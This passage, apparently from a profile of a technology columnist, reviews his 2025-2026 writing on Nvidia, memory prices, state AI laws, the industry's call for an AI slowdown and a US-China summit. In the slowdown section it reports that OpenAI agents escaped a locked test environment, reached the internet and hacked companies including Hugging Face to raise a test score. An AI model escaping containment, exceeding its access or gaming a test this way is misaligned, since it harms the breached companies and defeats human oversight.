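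He was much less sure that the best AI was useful. He wrote that nobody really knew what to do with Grok-3, that it would certainly still get a lot wrong, and that beating other models on a benchmark did not show it was much more useful. But he argued that even if AI was overhyped, "a great deal more Nvidia chips will be bought" before people found that out.

Events the following year supported Lee's view on spending. The Nightly's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reports that analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to spend roughly $475 billion on capital projects in 2026. Investors had earlier feared cuts. Lee's doubts about AI's usefulness have held up less well, and he has partly dropped them. He was letting Harold run his calendar 19 months after he asked "So what?" about Grok-3.

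In the DeepSeek column, Lee also acknowledged several threats to Nvidia. The company had run into problems moving to its newer Blackwell chips, and the US government might tighten limits on exports to China, though he thought neither was likely to set it back much. It also faced competition from other chips, including those Amazon designs for itself. That competition helps to explain a deal he wrote about on 3 September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and the data to train them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that it has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Lee's headline called the deal "a bargain hedge", meaning a cheap way to limit a possible loss elsewhere.

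Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics chip industry, describes what the loss might be. The largest AI developers are among Nvidia's biggest customers and have the strongest reasons to design their own chips. Anthropic has held talks with Samsung about making one, according to The Information. If a few such companies came to dominate AI, Nvidia would depend on customers who were trying to replace its chips. Freely shared models spread the work across thousands of organisations, most of them too small to design a chip, and Nvidia's general-purpose chips suit that market well.

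The word "bargain" is harder to defend. Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, so $13 billion is cheap mainly relative to the value of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. The hedge also depends on developers continuing to trust the site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep it open to everyone and not to require Nvidia's technology, but Axios is watching for signs that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. That might raise chip sales for a while, but it could also drive away the community that Nvidia paid for.

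Twelve days after the Hugging Face column, Lee made his boldest claim about chips when he wrote that AI companies would need all their data centres and more, even in a slowdown. Investors worried that chipmakers would suffer, but according to his headline, their shares would "weather any AI slowdown".

There is a good case for the first half of that. Companies need chips to run their existing models as well as to train new ones, and an agent that spends ten minutes comparing prices uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question. If millions of people start using agents like Muse, demand could grow even while the models stay the same. But the spending that followed DeepSeek is weak evidence for it, because the companies were racing each other in 2025, as Lee's example of xAI showed, and a slowdown would weaken that motive for buying chips.

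The claim about shares is riskier, because a share price reflects the growth that investors expect. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment behind the early internet, lost more than 80 per cent of its market value after March 2000, even though internet use kept rising. Chipmakers' shares could fall in the same way even if every data centre were full. A good autumn for those shares would not settle the question, because companies order chips and plan data centres well ahead, so a slowdown might take a year or more to affect orders.

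### The bill for everyone else

Demand for chips also affects people who never use an AI agent. In January 2026 Lee warned in a headline that "The AI Memory Crunch Is Coming for Your Wallet". The chips in AI data centres need large amounts of very fast memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, as well as most of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. When they give more of their factory space to AI customers, who pay more, ordinary memory becomes scarce and its price rises. Micron had announced in December that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand. If Lee is right that demand for data centres would survive a slowdown, slowing AI development would do little to ease the shortage, and shoppers would have to wait for new factories.

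Apple buys a great deal of that memory, but Lee's column on its new $2,000 iPhone was the only one of his six columns in September, up to the 24th, that was not about AI. John Ternus had succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive at the start of the month. Lee pointed out that Apple's 160,000 employees knew Ternus well, but most of the public would be judging him for the first time as he made the case for an extremely expensive phone. He called it Ternus's "Steve Jobs moment", after the Apple founder famous for his product launches. In 2019 Lee had written that keynote speeches no longer made the news in Silicon Valley, but half of these six columns were about launches, those of Muse, its pendant and the iPhone.

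## His columns on AI policy, risk and a slowdown

Lee is gentler with AI products than with the politicians who set AI policy. Between November 2025 and March 2026 he wrote three columns attacking the White House for trying to stop American states from making their own AI rules. In September 2026, when AI companies called for a slowdown, he criticised President Donald Trump for refusing to acknowledge a "pivotal moment".

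### The fight over state laws

A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, which American lawyers call preemption. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, so states began writing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a moratorium on these laws. Lawyers disagreed about its scope, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from Trump's tax bill.

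On 20 November, Republicans in Congress tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress can't easily reject. The same day, Lee (2025) objected in *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake* that the White House was about to ignore the Senate's vote. He called the attempt a long shot and warned that if it failed, Trump would force the ban through by executive order. His main concern was that the measure would let a few technology executives decide how AI develops "and for whose benefit".

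The administration had a serious argument for a single set of rules. According to The Blaze, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that 50 different sets would create a chaotic patchwork, stifle innovation and weaken America in the global AI race. Small companies would probably suffer most, since they can't afford lawyers in every state. Sacks also argued that the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate this kind of economic activity. A former White House aide, writing for Fox News, cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model because it set national standards when the internet was young.

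That example supports Lee's argument more than Sacks's. Congress debated and passed the 1996 act, which contained rules, whereas the moratorium would have overridden state laws and put little in their place. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, later made a similar complaint in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), writing that the administration had proposed penalising states "without any federal substitute".

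Lee's complaint applies much better to the executive order than to the Senate vote. Senators who reject one version of a measure may reasonably consider another, and asking them to vote again is not ignoring them.

Events unfolded in the sequence Lee had described. The measure failed after members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted it. ArcaMax reported that this was the industry's second such defeat of the year and a disappointment for Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. QOSHE's *The Trump administration wants to take the seat belts off AI* (2025), a reposted opinion essay, cites polling in which Americans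 opposed AI moratoriums by three to one.

### "Silicon Valley First"

The day before Trump signed the order, Lee published his most detailed argument about AI policy, *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (Lee, 2025). He asked whether the administration was putting America first or Silicon Valley first, and said he was "leaning sharply" towards the second answer. The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld republished the column two days later.

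As evidence, Lee pointed to a contradiction over China. Sacks had said that states must give way or China would "race ahead". But the industry had just persuaded Congress to drop a clause that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before foreign ones, and the government was now letting Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. Lee concluded that China was a "useful bogeyman" until Big Tech wanted to sell there.

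Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take business from Huawei. That would be another way to reconcile selling chips to China with wanting fast development at home. Lee gave a good reason to doubt this argument, though he did not present it as a reply. After so many American changes of mind, he pointed out, a Chinese company might wonder how long it could keep buying the chips. A company with that worry has a strong reason to develop an alternative.

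Lee conceded that the patchwork of state laws made building AI slower and more complicated. He defended the states because Congress had failed to act on data privacy and the harms of social media, and state lawmakers remembered this. Some of their laws protected children from chatbots, and others dealt with discrimination by companies that use AI to choose job candidates. Sacks said existing laws could handle such problems. Lee called this unconvincing but did not say which harms existing laws missed. Sacks had a reasonable point about hiring, because federal discrimination law already applies to employers who use software. His case was weaker on chatbots, because courts had barely begun to decide when a company is liable for what its chatbot tells a child.

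Lee also noticed that Sacks promised a federal "framework" rather than a federal law. In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for AI, which Republican leaders in the House called a road map to legislation. The framework urged Congress to preempt state AI safety laws, according to Nam in *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*. In *The White House’s AI Plan Is Anything But*, Lee (2026) dismissed it as a blueprint for AI companies to carry on with "business as usual" and said states should keep making their own rules.

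Big Tech soon stopped getting its way. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By late May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", an idea that the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) criticizes. Liccardo describes a "whiplash-inducing" period in which the administration suggested blocking the release of unsafe models, backtracked, and then delayed an order on government scrutiny.

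Trump eventually signed an AI order with a 30-day review period. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the order was a mistake and called it "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing". Lee had attributed the administration's policy to the industry's influence, which was real but mattered less once officials thought AI threatened national security.

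### The "tech left"

Lee's column of 13 January 2026, *The ‘Tech Left’ Stirs, But It’s Different This Time* (Lee, 2026), was about immigration enforcement, not AI rules. Six days earlier, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement agent had killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The column began with the technology executives who had lined up behind Trump at his inauguration, a sight that suggested Silicon Valley's resistance to him was dead. Lee argued that recent events, especially the killing, had woken a latent "tech left".

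He recalled that in 2017 even Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had joined a protest against Trump's travel ban. This time Lee quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who wrote that everyone had a responsibility to speak up. But Nikhil Thorat of Anthropic admitted, "I don’t really have a call to action beyond this." Lee asked what these people would do next.

There was good reason to expect little to come of a few posts on X, especially as the companies had a lot to lose by angering a White House that was helping them. Then, on 24 January, federal officers killed Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. More than 450 technology workers signed a letter asking their chief executives to demand that ICE leave American cities and to cancel company contracts with it. Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026) reports that most of the executives had stayed silent. But by 27 January, OpenAI's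 Sam Altman had told his staff that ICE was "going too far", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also condemned the violence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026).

Lee was right that something was changing, though 450 people are a tiny share of the workforce at companies like Google and Amazon. Six months later, a much larger group of AI workers organised over the technology itself.

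### How AI companies came to ask for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which Nvidia later agreed to buy. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the model broke in to get a higher score on an internal test.

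The 1,134 people in that title signed a statement later in July called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI systems. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning.

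In early September Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned because he thought that self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, thought little of the resignation at first, but it became a national story after the Hugging Face breach. On 12 September Amodei went further than the July statement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind joined him.

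AI companies that worry about the risks still find it hard to slow down, because they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and one that keeps going while others slow gains a lead, so each has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. An agreement solves this only if the companies can check that the others are keeping to it. Governments face the same problem with each other, which is why the argument soon turned to China.

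The essay had critics on both sides. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country. John Thornhill, an FT columnist, was more worried that the companies were not careful enough, and noted that former employees said nobody should trust the companies on safety. He argued in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could bring a furious backlash and excessive regulation, so better safeguards were in the industry's interest. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already in front, which is an obvious commercial reason for suspicion.

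On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to his essay in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Trump, Xi and the summit

On 15 September, Lee published "A US-China Pact on AI Is Possible, But Not by Posturing", ahead of a meeting planned for later that month in Washington between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. He wrote that any hope of the summit doing something about the harms of AI "seems to have been dashed". He blamed Trump, who he thought was unwilling to face what the companies' call for a slowdown meant.

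Other writers that week were less gloomy, partly because they expected less. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautioned against ruling the two leaders out, since fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to discuss. Lee's Bloomberg Opinion colleague Catherine Thorbecke had argued a few days earlier that the best outcome would be enough visibility into each other's work to stop both sides "racing in the dark toward a cliff". She pointed out that China needed to improve on this, because only five of its ten leading developers had published any safety results with a release in the past year.

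Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the summit ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the trade truce. Axios reported that the United States had also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could be valuable. If an American AI system escaped and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

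Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

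Lee was therefore too pessimistic about the September summit, which produced at least the beginnings of cooperation. His pessimism was more justified if the measure is a slowdown, because neither meeting produced a published limit on how fast either country develops AI.

China's interests, as well as Trump's attitude, help explain that. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. China is still behind, contrary to Lee's 2019 prediction, so an equal slowdown would tend to preserve America's lead. Even a president who took the danger as seriously as Lee wanted would have to offer China a reason to agree.

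Writers disagree about what that reason should be. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Thorbecke objects to trading tariff truces or access to chips for promises about AI safety, because the risks cross borders regardless of trade terms. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, argues for beating China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Gina Raimondo was President Joe Biden's commerce secretary and oversaw the limits on chip exports that Trump later loosened. If Salib is right about leverage, the chip sales Lee criticised in December 2025 may have made a deal harder to reach.

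### What Lee has said about the risks of AI

Lee has been clearest about harms that are already happening. In the December column he cited "deeply troubling instances of AI-encouraged suicides" as a reason for states to protect children from chatbots. Several families had alleged this in lawsuits against chatbot companies. He also mentioned discrimination in hiring and complained that politicians had paid too little attention to what AI might do to jobs, though he did not predict how many people would lose work. His column on dictation software was about a less obvious harm, that people lose the thinking they do when they write.

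He has said much less about deliberate misuse. He noted that earlier American policy had tried to keep advanced chips from Chinese military use, but no statement from him turned up on AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, on whether people could lose control of AI, or on whether the companies' assurances about safety are believable. He may have addressed these subjects on television or podcasts, where he also discusses technology.

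Lee came closest to giving a view on the companies' assurances in his 2023 column on secretive chatbot developers, in which he put openness ahead of worries about existential threats. By September 2026 he was criticising a president for not taking the companies' call for a slowdown seriously enough. He had evidently come to think the call mattered, but in the paragraph he posted on his website he wrote only of "the harms of artificial intelligence", without specifying which harms.
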